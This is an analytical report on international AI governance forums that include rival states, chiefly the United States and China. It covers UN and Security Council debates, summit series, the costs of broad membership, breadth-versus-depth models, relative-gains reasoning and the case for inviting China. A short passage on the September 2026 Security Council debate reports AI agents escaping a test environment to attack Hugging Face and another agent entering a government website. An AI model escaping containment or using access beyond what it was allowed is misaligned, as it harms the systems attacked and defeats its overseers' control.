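# Running international AI forums that include rival states: what it costs and how the costs are managed

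## The AI forums and what divides their members

International AI forums are standing or recurring meetings at which governments discuss rules for artificial intelligence (AI). They range from series of summits to conferences that draft treaties, and most are only a few years old. The United Nations Security Council, the 15-state body responsible for international peace and security, held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, at Britain's initiative, and its second in December 2024, at the initiative of the United States, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). The number of delegations that raised AI in the yearly debate of the UN General Assembly, where every member state may speak, rose from five in 2022 to 128 in September 2026, by the count of the debate's chairman reported in The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger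 say in shaping AI future* (2026).

The governments that meet in these forums have different political systems, and some are rivals. Their disagreements and distrust delay decisions, weaken the forums' texts and add expense. In this report, "friction" means any of these effects.

### Kinds of forum

A universal forum is open to every state, while a club admits only states that meet some test, such as shared values, technical capability or a useful place in a supply chain. Many forums of both kinds decide by consensus, meaning that a decision passes if no participating state formally objects. This requires less than unanimous approval, since a government that dislikes a text can let it through by staying silent, but it also allows any one government to block any decision.

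The UN General Assembly can override a minority by vote, but it often seeks consensus. In August 2025, it agreed by consensus to set up a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel to inform it. Spain and Costa Rica led many months of negotiations to reach that agreement, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

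*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a G7 summit, the first session of the Global Dialogue and two further UN conferences within about six weeks of summer 2026, with a large Chinese conference soon after. The signatory figures in the table come from the same paper.

| Kind of forum | Members | Decision rule | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
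| Summit series: the AI summits (Bletchley Park 2023, Paris 2025, New Delhi 2026) and REAIM, on military AI | States that the host invites, with companies and researchers | Each state chooses whether to sign | Non-binding declarations |
| Universal UN bodies: General Assembly, Global Dialogue | All 193 UN members | Assembly: majority vote or consensus; Dialogue: discussion | Resolutions, debates, yearly reports of the scientific panel |
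| UN Security Council | 15 states, five of them permanent | Nine votes, with a veto for each permanent member | Resolutions that can bind all UN members; on AI, chiefly debates |
| Weapons-treaty talks: autonomous weapons, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | States party to the treaty | Consensus | Reports and draft treaty language |
| Clubs: G7, OECD, the US-led Pax Silica | G7: seven rich democracies and the EU; OECD: mostly wealthy democracies; Pax Silica: 24 signatories | G7 and OECD: consensus; Pax Silica: states sign a declaration | Declarations, principles, supply-chain projects |
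| China-led bodies: World AI Conference, World AI Cooperation Organization | Conference: guests of the host; organisation: 29 signatories of its founding agreement | Conference: the host sets the agenda; organisation: its founding agreement | Action plans, cooperation projects |
| Bilateral talks: United States and China | Two governments | Both must agree | Arrangements on narrow subjects, such as notice of AI incidents |

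States mostly discuss military AI in separate forums, and the Global Dialogue excludes military uses. Diplomats long treated military AI as a question about autonomous weapons. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, observes that only since 2023 have they paid growing attention to its other military uses, in the UN and at the REAIM summits.

### Value divergence and strategic rivalry

Value divergence and strategic rivalry divide the members of AI forums. Value divergence is disagreement about what AI rules should protect, such as individual rights, state sovereignty, economic development, or the freedom to build and sell. In a strategic rivalry, each state fears that the other will use its gains against it. This fear could lead two governments to withhold their test results from each other even if they agreed entirely on what AI rules are for.

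States can be strategic rivals without differing in ideology or policy, and they can differ without being rivals. The two divisions are easy to confuse because the United States and China have both. The Soviet Union and China shared an official ideology but fought on their common border in 1969. The United States and most EU members are military allies, yet they disagree about how far the law should restrain AI developers. France and the United States are an intermediate case. President Emmanuel Macron told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that every region should have its own computing power and language models, and should be able to audit the systems it uses rather than depend on a few private firms, as Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reported. He added that France meant to take part in the race to build the most advanced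 models. That evidence is too weak to call the two countries strategic rivals, but it shows a similar worry about another country's lead.

This difference matters to a host because negotiators can often settle a dispute about values by changing the communiqué. They drop the offending sentence or choose one that each side can read in its own way, though this leaves the text with less content. Changing the text does not stop a government from fearing what its rival will do with a chip, a test method or a year's head start.

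American statements at the UN show how the emphasis can move from values to relative position. At the Security Council's 2023 meeting on AI, the deputy US ambassador, Jeffrey DeLaurentis, warned that no member state should use AI to censor or repress people, as The Express Tribune reported in *UN Security Council meets for first time on AI risks*. In September 2026 President Donald Trump, who now prefers the word "superintelligence" for the technology, told the General Assembly that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot" and that whoever wins superintelligence wins, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*. A human-rights clause would not resolve that concern about relative position.

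### The Security Council debate of 23 September 2026

France held the Council's rotating presidency that month and called a ministerial meeting on AI and international security. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), it was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. France argued that the Council should take up the matter because AI puts dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise within more people's reach. In 2023, Russia had questioned whether the Council should be discussing AI at all.

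Two incidents involving AI agents had helped the French case. In July, agents built by OpenAI had broken out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On the day of the meeting, the Australian prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government website in June. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face addressed the Council, as did Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel.

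Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied for the United States that the speed of progress was no reason to pause development or constrain it with "new global governance structures", and that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance", according to dpa-AFX. The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports his argument that governments cannot govern a technology they do not understand, so the Council and bodies like it should share good practice and help states build expertise. On accountability, he said that Americans' representatives would regulate on Americans' behalf and that other delegations should do the same at home. He pointed to testing with the leading laboratories and to clearinghouses for software vulnerabilities as evidence that the United States was acting.

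So the United States objects to common authority but remains open to contact. In June, Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, said the administration opposed working with international bodies on AI frameworks but was still talking to allies about joint responses to certain security threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026). The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presents "real AI sovereignty" as the alternative to global governance. In practice, according to CSIS, this means helping partner countries build national systems on American infrastructure, which makes American technology the de facto standard. The same analysis finds both kinds of division in the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan criticizes international efforts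 that promote "cultural agendas" at odds with American values, and it lists countering Chinese influence in international bodies as a task.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, took nearly the opposite position, accusing "certain major Powers" of seeking "digital hegemony" through monopoly. In the fullest account of his speech, *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), which the Chinese regional news site 东南网 carried from the state agency Xinhua, he defended each country's right to choose its own AI products and attacked exclusive "small circles" that force others to pick a side. He also argued that blocs split technical standards and leave systems incompatible, which is itself a security hazard. He wanted the UN to be the main channel for AI governance, with more weight for developing countries, and he invited states to join the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new Shanghai body that China initiated.

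China's demands on procedure are less clear than the headlines suggest. CNews' *Китай попытался перехватить контроль над ИИ у США* (2026), a Russian account drawing on Politico, reports that Fu called for a global governance system "based on consensus". The Chinese text refers to a framework that enjoys broad consensus, which commits China neither to a system in which any state may block a decision nor to one that most states happen to support. Two months later, in Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026), Fu again asked the Council to support the UN as the main channel and warned against stretching the idea of national security to justify technological barriers.

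Western analysts see self-interest behind China's proposals for AI governance. CSIS argues that making rules by international consensus would dilute American influence, and that Chinese complaints about "technological barriers" refer to US export controls. Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI* for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that Beijing sees AI governance as a way to entrench state control rather than protect individual liberty, and expects it to promote the same outlook abroad. The Chinese proposals could still be sincere, since a government can want a UN process both because it believes in one and because it expects to do well there.

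Russia's deputy ambassador wanted humans to keep control of AI and each state to decide which controls were necessary at national level. He said any international dialogue should be intergovernmental and based on consensus, according to 尚 and 谭 (2026) in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*. Russia was therefore closer to the United States on where authority should lie than either was to France, whose foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, urged states to write rules together within the UN. The meeting ended without an international agreement, according to RMF24's Polish report *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*. Trump received President Xi Jinping in Washington the next day, after the two governments had discussed a system for notifying each other of serious AI incidents.

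### Europe and the poorer states

European governments have gone furthest in treating AI rules as protection for the individual. The EU's AI Act bans some uses and puts legal duties on those who build or use systems that could endanger people's safety or basic rights. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in 2024. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reported that the British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Security Council that governments could not leave protection of the public to technology companies. In Geneva in July, the EU's delegate had asked for an independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. But the European position is less fixed than it sounds abroad, as the EU showed in 2026 when it postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems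 by 16 months.

Poorer states put capacity-building first, meaning help with infrastructure, skills and institutions. Before the Geneva session the UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions, and Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building at the top. Most other groups put safety first. People who write to a UN consultation don't represent the world's population, but that alone is unlikely to explain the split between governments and everyone else. The scientific panel's first report gives a reason for it. The United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. A country with almost none of the rest has little AI capacity to restrain and needs to acquire much more.

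The Congolese foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Council that developing countries should not be mere recipients of standards that they had little part in shaping. Other governments also want a say but differ on what form it should take. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) records that Türkiye asked for a UN convention on AI, while Pakistan backed calls to pace the most advanced systems, provided that this did not become "a new form of gatekeeping". South Korea, a high-income country, offered a global AI hub to spread the benefits. Many of these governments also disagree with Europe over expertise. CSIS found in 2025 that Western states generally wanted an independent scientific panel chosen on merit, whereas many developing countries stressed the right of states to shape it.

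### Where the lines run

Disagreements over AI governance often cut across the line between democracies and autocracies. According to CSIS, the United States was alone in pushing back against multilateral AI governance in the UN discussions of September 2025. A year later, French and British ministers were again asking for international rules that it opposed. This opposition is recent. The first Trump administration endorsed the OECD's AI principles in 2019, and the Biden administration supported the Bletchley declaration in 2023 and sponsored a General Assembly resolution on AI in 2024. The United States now refuses texts that its allies sign, including the 2025 Paris summit declaration, which both France and China accepted.

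Domestic practices don't divide neatly by regime either. Basu points out that India and Indonesia, both democracies, increasingly use internet shutdowns and content blocking, as Iran and Russia do. In May 2026 he also doubted that developing countries would adopt all of China's programme, since many value human-rights safeguards as well as Chinese equipment, and he observed that they had not backed its new institutions. That changed in July, when 29 countries, still a small part of the UN's membership, signed up to the Shanghai organisation.

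American-led clubs have similarly mixed memberships. Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips and minerals, admitted Germany, the Netherlands, the EU and authoritarian Kazakhstan in June 2026. At the meeting where they joined, 34 other governments and the United States issued a statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI.

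## Judging whether a forum is productive and what wider membership costs it

A forum's productivity is what it achieves for the effort spent, which can't be judged by the number of governments alone. The Pax Silica meeting of June 2026 ended with a statement from 35 governments. Ten months earlier, the 193 members of the UN General Assembly had agreed by consensus to create the Global Dialogue. Comparing the two also requires knowing how long each text took to agree, how much the governments committed to do, and whether any of them has since acted differently.

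### Five measures of results

The simplest measure of a forum's productivity is the number of decisions it makes. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) come close to using this measure when they credit the first two AI summits with the Bletchley declaration, safety commitments from leading companies, an international scientific report and the founding of national AI safety institutes. A count gives each item the same weight, although a declaration needs only signatures and an institute needs staff and a budget. It also depends on drafting habits, since one body may put into a single communiqué what another spreads over twenty resolutions. In *Decision-making in international organizations*, Sommerer, Squatrito and colleagues (2021) dealt with differences in drafting by splitting communiqués into separate decisions and comparing each organisation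 only with its own past. They acknowledge that a count may still rise because members want to look busy.

Depth is how far an agreement requires states to change what they do. A promise to publish a national AI strategy is shallow for a government that already has one and deeper for a government that doesn't. Legal form is a poor guide to depth, because a binding treaty can restate existing law. Nobody can observe what a government would have done without the agreement, so an analyst has to infer it from what the government had announced or budgeted for beforehand.

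A third measure is the share of the relevant capability that an agreement covers. When the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals took effect in 1989, it had only 29 member states and the European Community, but these accounted for 82% of world consumption of the main chemicals, as Gilligan (2004) points out in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* By the UN scientific panel's figures, a text without the United States, such as the 2025 Paris declaration, covers at most a quarter of the computing power of the largest AI supercomputers, while a text without China could cover 85%. But the relevant capability depends on the danger. Criminals can misuse a freely downloadable model with very little computing power, so a country with no supercomputers may still matter a great deal for that problem.

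Time to decision is an unreliable measure of productivity because the average leaves out unfinished talks, such as those on autonomous weapons. A forum can also decide quickly by avoiding contested issues. Polat's *Constitutions of international organisations*, which compares the rules of debate in more than 110 bodies, notes that limits on discussion time speed up decisions but risk lowering their quality and legitimacy, because delegates have less chance to exchange information and challenge it.

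Later compliance with commitments seems to be the measure of success closest to a forum's purpose, but governments tend to sign what they already intended to do. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that a treaty with near-perfect compliance may have required very little. Compliance can also be hard for outsiders to check. At the Seoul summit in 2024, companies promised to present frameworks for managing risk at the Paris summit. Anyone can see whether a company has published its framework, but it is much harder to learn whether the company ever held back a model because of it.

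These measures have no common unit, and adding them into one score would hide where they conflict. It is more useful to compare them for two forums with the same task, or for one forum before and after a change, as the military AI summits allow. A forum that makes many decisions with little depth has usually avoided the hard subjects. When decisions have great depth but little coverage, the states most in need of restraint have stayed away.

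### The cost ledger

Conveners spend time, money and political capital, and make concessions, to keep participants and critics on board. The list below separates six costs so that a reduction in one does not hide an increase in another.

| Cost | What it consists of | What a rival's presence tends to add |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Staff time, draft texts, visits to capitals | Separate soundings with each side, and a fallback text |
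| Bargaining | Negotiating days, trades between issues | More positions to reconcile, and threats to walk out |
| Concessions in content | Commitments dropped or blurred to keep a signature | Pressure on the clauses that matter most to the other side |
| Security | Vetting, secure venues, technical material held back | A risk that shared test methods or software flaws help the rival |
| Domestic politics | Persuading legislatures, allies and the press | Charges of weakness, or of lending the rival respectability |
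| Upkeep | Secretariat, interim meetings, finding the next host | Disputes over location, staffing and control |

Different people bear these costs. The host pays for most of the preparation, whereas a weakened clause harms the people it would have protected. A forum's budget can therefore be small even when its total costs are high. An analyst who has already marked a text down for its lack of depth should not subtract the concessions again, because that would count the same loss twice.

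Forums can reduce some costs by accepting others. Velasco and colleagues observe that the summit series has relied heavily on each host's ability to organise a complex event quickly and secure commitments, and that later hosts may know less about advanced AI than the early ones did. They recommend choosing hosts two years ahead, keeping a small core team from one summit to the next and holding meetings between summits. This would make each summit easier to prepare but the series more expensive to maintain.

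Hooghe and Marks (2014), in *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*, argue that reaching and running agreements takes more effort in larger organisations with wider responsibilities, and that states hand tasks to international officials partly for this reason. The burden could grow quickly, because the number of possible pairs of parties rises faster than the number of parties. A forum of 29 parties, the number of states that signed the founding agreement of China's Shanghai organisation, contains 406 possible pairs. A forum of 85 has roughly three times as many parties but almost nine times as many pairs, 3,570.

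In hardly any forum, though, does every pair of states negotiate separately. Most small delegations never negotiate separately with most others, and many states speak through blocs such as the EU. If 85 states formed five blocs of 17, there would be ten pairs of blocs and 680 pairs of states within them, about a fifth of the 3,570 pairs there would be without blocs. Even that probably overstates the number of negotiations, since blocs often have routines for settling a common position. But blocs also make positions harder to change, because a spokesman who wants to accept a compromise may first have to consult 17 governments. A single pair of rivals can also take up more of a host's time than hundreds of pairs of friendly states.

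Failure to win domestic approval can cancel a forum's other results. Most important agreements need approval from a legislature, and Bernauer's *On Commitment Levels and Compliance Mechanisms* cites the American failure to ratify the Kyoto Protocol on climate change as a prominent case of a legislature rejecting what negotiators had agreed. By then, other governments may have weakened the text to win over a country that never joins.

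### Does breadth have to cost depth?

Breadth is how many of the relevant states an agreement covers. The usual argument that greater breadth reduces depth comes from Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998). Gilligan restates it with eleven states, ordered from the most willing to limit pollution to the least. The members vote by majority on one limit for everybody, and the limit that the middle member prefers wins because any stricter or looser proposal loses to it. If all eleven join, the rule is the limit the sixth state prefers, whereas if only the five most willing join, it is the stricter limit the third state prefers. This is the reasoning behind the advice to start with a committed core and admit others as they become willing to accept its standards.

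Gilligan replies that the conclusion depends on the assumption that every member must accept the same limit. Many agreements don't require this. The Kyoto Protocol, for instance, set different emission levels for different countries. If a reluctant state joins on easier terms, the committed members have no reason to relax their own limits, because the newcomer wants permission to pollute and gains nothing from their pollution.

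He tests this with a bargaining model. One state proposes a list of members and an emissions limit for each, the invited states accept or refuse, and any refusal sends the talks into another round. Members later punish cheating by returning to their old emission levels for a time. In his numerical example, four states would each emit 1 unit if left alone and a fifth would emit 2. With all five in the treaty, the proposer emits 0.51, the three other willing states 0.11 each, and the reluctant state 1.34, for a total of about 2.18. If the four exclude the fifth, it goes on emitting 2. The proposer then emits slightly less, 0.47, but the other three emit more, 0.33 each, because the proposer can't ask as much of them without the fifth state's cuts to offer in return. The total rises to about 3.47, so in this example the treaty with more members also achieves deeper cuts.

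The model has limits that matter for AI. The reluctant state would be better off outside the treaty, where it could benefit from the others' restraint without limiting itself. It joins only because Gilligan assumes that no treaty takes effect until every invited state accepts, and he concedes that real treaties seldom work like that. Tailored terms also give governments a reason to hide what they would accept, in the hope of an easier offer, which prolongs the talks. And the trade-off returns on subjects that need a common rule. Gilligan's examples are Europe's single currency and its common external tariff. A shared format for reporting AI incidents would be similar, since it would be of little use if each country filled in a different form.

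Both theories describe the moment a forum is founded. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* models membership over time and finds a trade-off between narrow agreements that are deep and long-lived and broad ones that are shallow and short-lived. This counts against the hope that a broad but weak forum will grow stronger if its members keep meeting. The historical record is more mixed. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the post-war trade treaty, began in 1947 with 23 members, about 60% of the world's market economies, and soon admitted some very protectionist ones. European integration, however, deepened even as membership grew.

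In *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001), Barbara Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal argued that the best size for an institution depends on the problem it addresses. They favoured restrictive membership where states are strongly tempted to cheat, so that those who don't contribute cannot enjoy the benefits, and where governments are unsure of one another's intentions, because a demanding entry test shows who is serious. They favoured a larger membership where the main dispute is over who gets what, because it offers more possible trades.

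The member states of an AI forum face all of these problems at once. A ban on some dangerous line of development would tempt every laboratory's home government to cheat. States would also disagree over how to distribute computing power and training for officials. On the rational-design account, one membership list is unlikely to suit both problems. The account is less helpful when the state most likely to cheat is also the one whose restraint matters most. Excluding that state would let members deny it chips or test results, but would not stop its accidents from affecting other countries.

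### When a rival's gain counts as a loss

The states in Gilligan's model care about how much pollution reaches them, but not about whether a neighbour gets a better deal. Strategic rivals do care about that, and Joseph Grieco's *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988) expresses a state's satisfaction with a deal as U = V − k(W − V), where V is its own gain, W is its partner's gain and k is the weight it gives to the gap between them. Between close allies k may be near zero. It rises with hostility and with how easily the gain can be turned into military power.

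Suppose a deal on sharing safety research is worth 3 to one state and 5 to its rival, and the first state scores a deal as its own gain minus k times the amount by which its rival gains more. If k is 1, the state scores the deal at 3 − 2 = 1 and accepts. If k is 2, it scores the deal at 3 − 4 = −1 and refuses, although the deal would have left it better off than before. It would still accept a deal worth 2 to each side, because the gap is zero. Rivals may therefore prefer a small equal bargain to a larger unequal one, and so reach shallower agreements even when they don't disagree about values.

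*Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Snidal, 1991) argues that this fear applies fully only when there are just two states. When there are more, a government that refuses every unequal deal falls behind those that accept them. Suppose the first state in the example has nine equally important rivals, only one of which is party to the deal, and compares itself with their average. The rivals gain an average of 5 ÷ 9, or about 0.56, while the first state gains 3, so it accepts the deal however large k is.

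How reassuring this is for AI depends on which states are involved. The United States and China together hold about 90% of the computing power in the scientific panel's figures, so their relationship is close to the two-state case in which Snidal agreed that relative gains matter most. President Trump's remark that whoever wins superintelligence wins implies a very high k. Snidal's argument applies more strongly to France, India or South Korea, which have many possible partners and competitors. The subject also matters, because a rival could gain little from notice of an accident but might gain a great deal from a method for finding flaws in software.

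Concern about relative gains also undermines Gilligan's solution. In his example, the reluctant state cuts its emissions to about two-thirds of its preferred level, while three of the willing states cut theirs to about a tenth. Governments that care about this gap would hardly accept such terms from a rival. They are likely to insist on equal obligations, which brings back the assumption that produced the trade-off.

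### A worked example

In this invented example, a club of like-minded states holds 60% of the world's computing used to build the most capable AI systems. Its members accept safety rules with a strictness of 6 on a scale from 0 to 10. A rival holds another 35% and applies no rules of its own. Multiplying the share of computing that an arrangement covers by the strictness of its rules gives a rough measure of the protection it provides.

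| Arrangement | Calculation | Total protection | Strictness for the least careful major developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Club alone | 0.60 × 6 | 3.60 | 0 |
| Rival joins, same rules for all | 0.95 × 3 | 2.85 | 3 |
| Rival joins, club keeps its own stricter rules | 0.60 × 6 + 0.35 × 3 | 4.65 | 3 |

If the rival will join only if everyone's strictness is halved, total protection falls from 3.6 to 2.85 and the club does better without the rival. The break-even strictness is 3.6 ÷ 0.95, or about 3.8. Judged by total protection alone, a host should want to include the rival only if it expects the common text to be stricter than that.

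It may be the wrong total. Adding up protection makes sense for harms that accumulate, such as biased decisions by many separate systems, where stricter rules in one country make up for laxer ones in another. Other dangers depend on the least careful developer. If one escaped system or one leaked weapon design could harm everybody, care taken in the club does little to offset carelessness outside it. The last column then decides the matter, and admitting the rival wins by 3 to 0. (This supposes that the states holding the last 5% of computing cannot build anything dangerous enough to count.)

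The result depends on what the rival would do on its own and whether it follows the rules after joining. If it already applied rules of strictness 2 at home, the total with the club alone would be 3.6 + 0.35 × 2 = 4.3, and the break-even strictness for a common rule would rise to about 4.5. If the rival joins, gets the rules weakened to 3 and then ignores them, only the club's 60% is still covered, at half the former strictness, so the total drops to 1.8 and the weakest developer is no safer than before.

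The third arrangement does best in both columns, and it follows from Gilligan's argument. Its weakness is political, because the club's members would have to accept limits twice as strict as their rival's in a field where they fear losing their lead, and explain why to their own companies.

### What statistical studies have found

Evidence from real agreements gives some support to each side. Among more than 200 global environmental treaties, those with more specific obligations, such as numerical targets, attracted fewer countries, while provisions for monitoring and enforcement had no measurable effect. Treaties that offered assistance to members attracted substantially more countries, and procedures for settling disputes also helped. Governments thus seem to avoid precise duties more than supervision, and a host can offset some of that reluctance by offering assistance. For AI, the finding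 about assistance fits poorer states, which put capacity-building first, but is less relevant to a rival that already has the computing power. The finding about monitoring may not apply to AI, because few environmental treaties require states to open up facilities with military value.

Evidence from trade agreements is mixed on whether wider membership weakens cooperation. Bearce and Eldredge, in *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, argue that the GATT and its successor, the World Trade Organization, promoted trade between their members less effectively as membership grew. They tested this with gravity models, which predict trade between two countries from factors such as the size of their economies and the distance between them. One suggested cause is decision-making by consensus, which left members free to replace forbidden tariffs with other kinds of protection. Among regional economic organisations,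 however, expert surveys show no relation between the number of members and the depth of cooperation. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, may reconcile these findings. They expect the trade-off in a group's first agreement, when preferences differ most, but not in follow-up agreements, and most AI forums are still at the first stage.

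The broadest evidence on output comes from Sommerer and colleagues, who studied the main decision-making bodies of 30 international organisations from 1980 to 2011. They compared each year's output with the same organisation's earlier record, and related the result to its voting rules, membership and other features. Organisations that made more use of majority voting produced more decisions in the long run. Moving from the lower to the upper quartile on the voting scale was associated with a rise of 0.14 in the long-term index. When the EU extended majority voting in 2009, the model predicted a rise of 0.05, and the observed rise was 0.04, or about 120 decisions. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, organisations that gave international officials more authority had lower output. The researchers suggest that governments may spend time and money supervising those officials.

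The size of the membership had no statistically significant effect. Neither did the share of democracies among the members or the similarity of their votes in the UN General Assembly. These results leave open whether admitting rivals slows a forum down. The estimate for long-term output is a fall of 0.002 per extra member, with a standard error of 0.003. Twenty more members could therefore mean anything from a fall of about 0.16, which would cancel the gain from majority voting, to a rise of about 0.08. Votes in the General Assembly are also a loose measure of rivalry, since two governments can vote alike on most resolutions and still fear each other's weapons. The paper attributes the Security Council's higher output in the 1990s to fewer great-power vetoes after the Cold War.

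A mixture of political systems may matter less in a forum with a narrow job. Tallberg and Vikberg (2025), in *Democracy, Autocracy, and the Design of International Organizations*, find that the balance of democracies and autocracies is related to an organisation's design only when the organisation has a general purpose. When it has a specific task, the two kinds of government have less reason to want different designs. The finding is about rules and powers, not results, but it suggests that a body for reporting AI incidents would be easier to share with autocracies than one that tries to govern AI as a whole.

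All such comparisons have to deal with selection. States don't join forums at random, and the problems that involve the whole world are often the hardest. A few neighbours can settle the rules for a shared river, but climate change involves nearly every state. If climate talks produce less, their size may explain little of the difference. The order in which states join can also matter. The states keenest to trade may have entered the GATT first, so the average benefit of membership would have fallen with each later arrival even if the newcomers had obstructed nobody.

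A raw comparison of AI institutions could easily mislead. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, sorted fifteen AI instruments and institutions by their entry test, and scored them out of 5, with one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. The four that require shared values average 3.5, and the four open to every state average 2. This gap may not reflect a penalty for openness, because two of the four open ones are recent Chinese initiatives that score 1 each. One is only a statement of intent, and the other is an organisation that did not yet exist when it was scored. The other two, both UN efforts, score 3 each, the same as the G7's AI process. The points also measure formal structure, which a body can have without placing obligations on its members.

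Sommerer and colleagues reduce the problem by comparing each organisation with itself over time, though an organisation may still admit new members just when its agenda is getting harder. A cleaner test would need membership to change for a reason unrelated to the agenda, such as an election. The AI summits come close, because the United States supported the Bletchley declaration in 2023 but, under a new president, refused to sign the Paris text in 2025. However, the French hosts had also widened the agenda to include work, innovation and culture, so the change of government may not be the only reason the texts differ.

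## Deciding which states to invite

Sommerer and colleagues found no clear effect of membership size on output, but a host still has to decide which states to invite, and rivals are the hardest case. Governments debated this most fully in 2023, when Britain had to decide whether to invite China to the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park. People still give most of the same reasons, although China's position in AI has changed a good deal since.

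### Reasons to invite a rival

The first reason to invite rival states is to include those that can build high-risk AI systems. In *Countdown to the AI Safety Summit*, a set of short essays from the London defence institute RUSI, AI policy researcher Huw Roberts gave the example of AI systems that make information about biological weapons easier to find. If China has no part in agreeing the safeguards, people can look for the same information on a Chinese system. Drawing on an expert workshop, Garfinkel and Heim wrote in *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?* that export controls on chips would probably only delay China's ability to build high-risk models.

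This argument has grown stronger as Chinese models have improved relative to American ones. In 2023 ChatGPT sometimes outperformed the Chinese company Baidu's chatbot even in Chinese, an American academic told Henshall (*Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, 2023). In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released a model that scored close to the leading American systems on tests, according to AI Central's *China Plants The Flag* (2026), and planned to let anyone download it. The best reply is that inviting a rival extends coverage only if the rival later behaves differently.

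Legitimacy is a separate reason to invite rival states. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that no set of rules could properly be called global without China's signature. But he also expected Nigeria, Brazil and India to demand a greater say, and inviting another great power does little to give them one. A host that wins support abroad by inviting a rival can also lose support at home.

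Some participants in Garfinkel and Heim's workshop thought that the chance to influence China would soon pass. They said Chinese AI policy still had some "plasticity", and that Beijing would accept a framework more readily if it had helped to write it. Air Street Press, an investor's publication that opposed the invitation, replied that Chinese policy was already set. It cited Chinese rules on algorithms and generated content, which it thought were mainly meant for political control. Those rules mostly concern what people may publish, so they are weaker evidence about China's policy on dangerous accidents or weapons, the subjects Britain had chosen. The argument from timing has also lost force since then, because China now has its own AI organisation and doesn't need a Western invitation to help write rules.

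A host may also learn something about a rival by inviting it. Cui Hongjian, of a Chinese foreign-policy institute, told the state newspaper Global Times that China's attendance would help Britain understand China's progress in AI and how it makes rules. Sceptics doubt that a delegate with an approved speech reveals much. Bill Drexel, of the Center for a New American Security, told Henshall that taking part in safety discussions might benefit Beijing in other ways, if only by buying time for its own AI development. Smaller talks could be more informative than a summit. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) made a case for Britain to work with China on a narrow subject, the danger that non-state groups misuse advanced AI or that a system escapes control.

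### Reasons to leave a rival out

Even supporters of inviting China tended to admit that its presence would take subjects off the agenda. Bradford (2023), a legal scholar, wrote that with China there, the summit could no longer deal with governments' use of AI to watch their own people. Darren Jones, a Labour MP who wanted China to attend, conceded that military AI would be off the agenda (UKTN, *China should be at UK's AI summit, says Labour's Darren Jones*, 2023). Roberts answered that like-minded governments already had other places for such work, including the G7 and the Council of Europe. This is a good answer if the aim is to agree rules among democracies, but it doesn't help people who are watched by a government that stays away from those forums.

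Opponents also doubted that China would keep its word. Air Street Press said that China was still breaking market-opening commitments it had made when it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Robert Trager, an Oxford specialist in AI governance, gave Henshall a counterexample, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which the United States and the Soviet Union both supported while their relations were bad. But that treaty mainly restrains third countries, so it is better evidence that rivals can limit the spread of a technology than that they will limit themselves. Drexel thought even narrow cooperation would be difficult. He said American diplomats complain that China puts its wider contest with the United States ahead of shared problems such as climate change.

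Another worry is that attendance gives a rival standing and a chance to steer the forum. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times treated the UK's invitation as a sign of China's standing in *UK inviting China to AI summit shows Beijing's indispensable significance* (2023). As an example of steering, Air Street Press described Chinese efforts to move authority over internet standards to the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency where only states can negotiate, and to install a former Huawei executive as its head. It said democracies had defeated many of these efforts. They could do so because they were also members, which weakens the case for staying out of forums that include China. A rival can also use its exclusion for publicity. China Daily (2023), another state newspaper, called it "ludicrous" that Chinese delegates might wait at the edge of the summit while like-minded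 countries made decisions.

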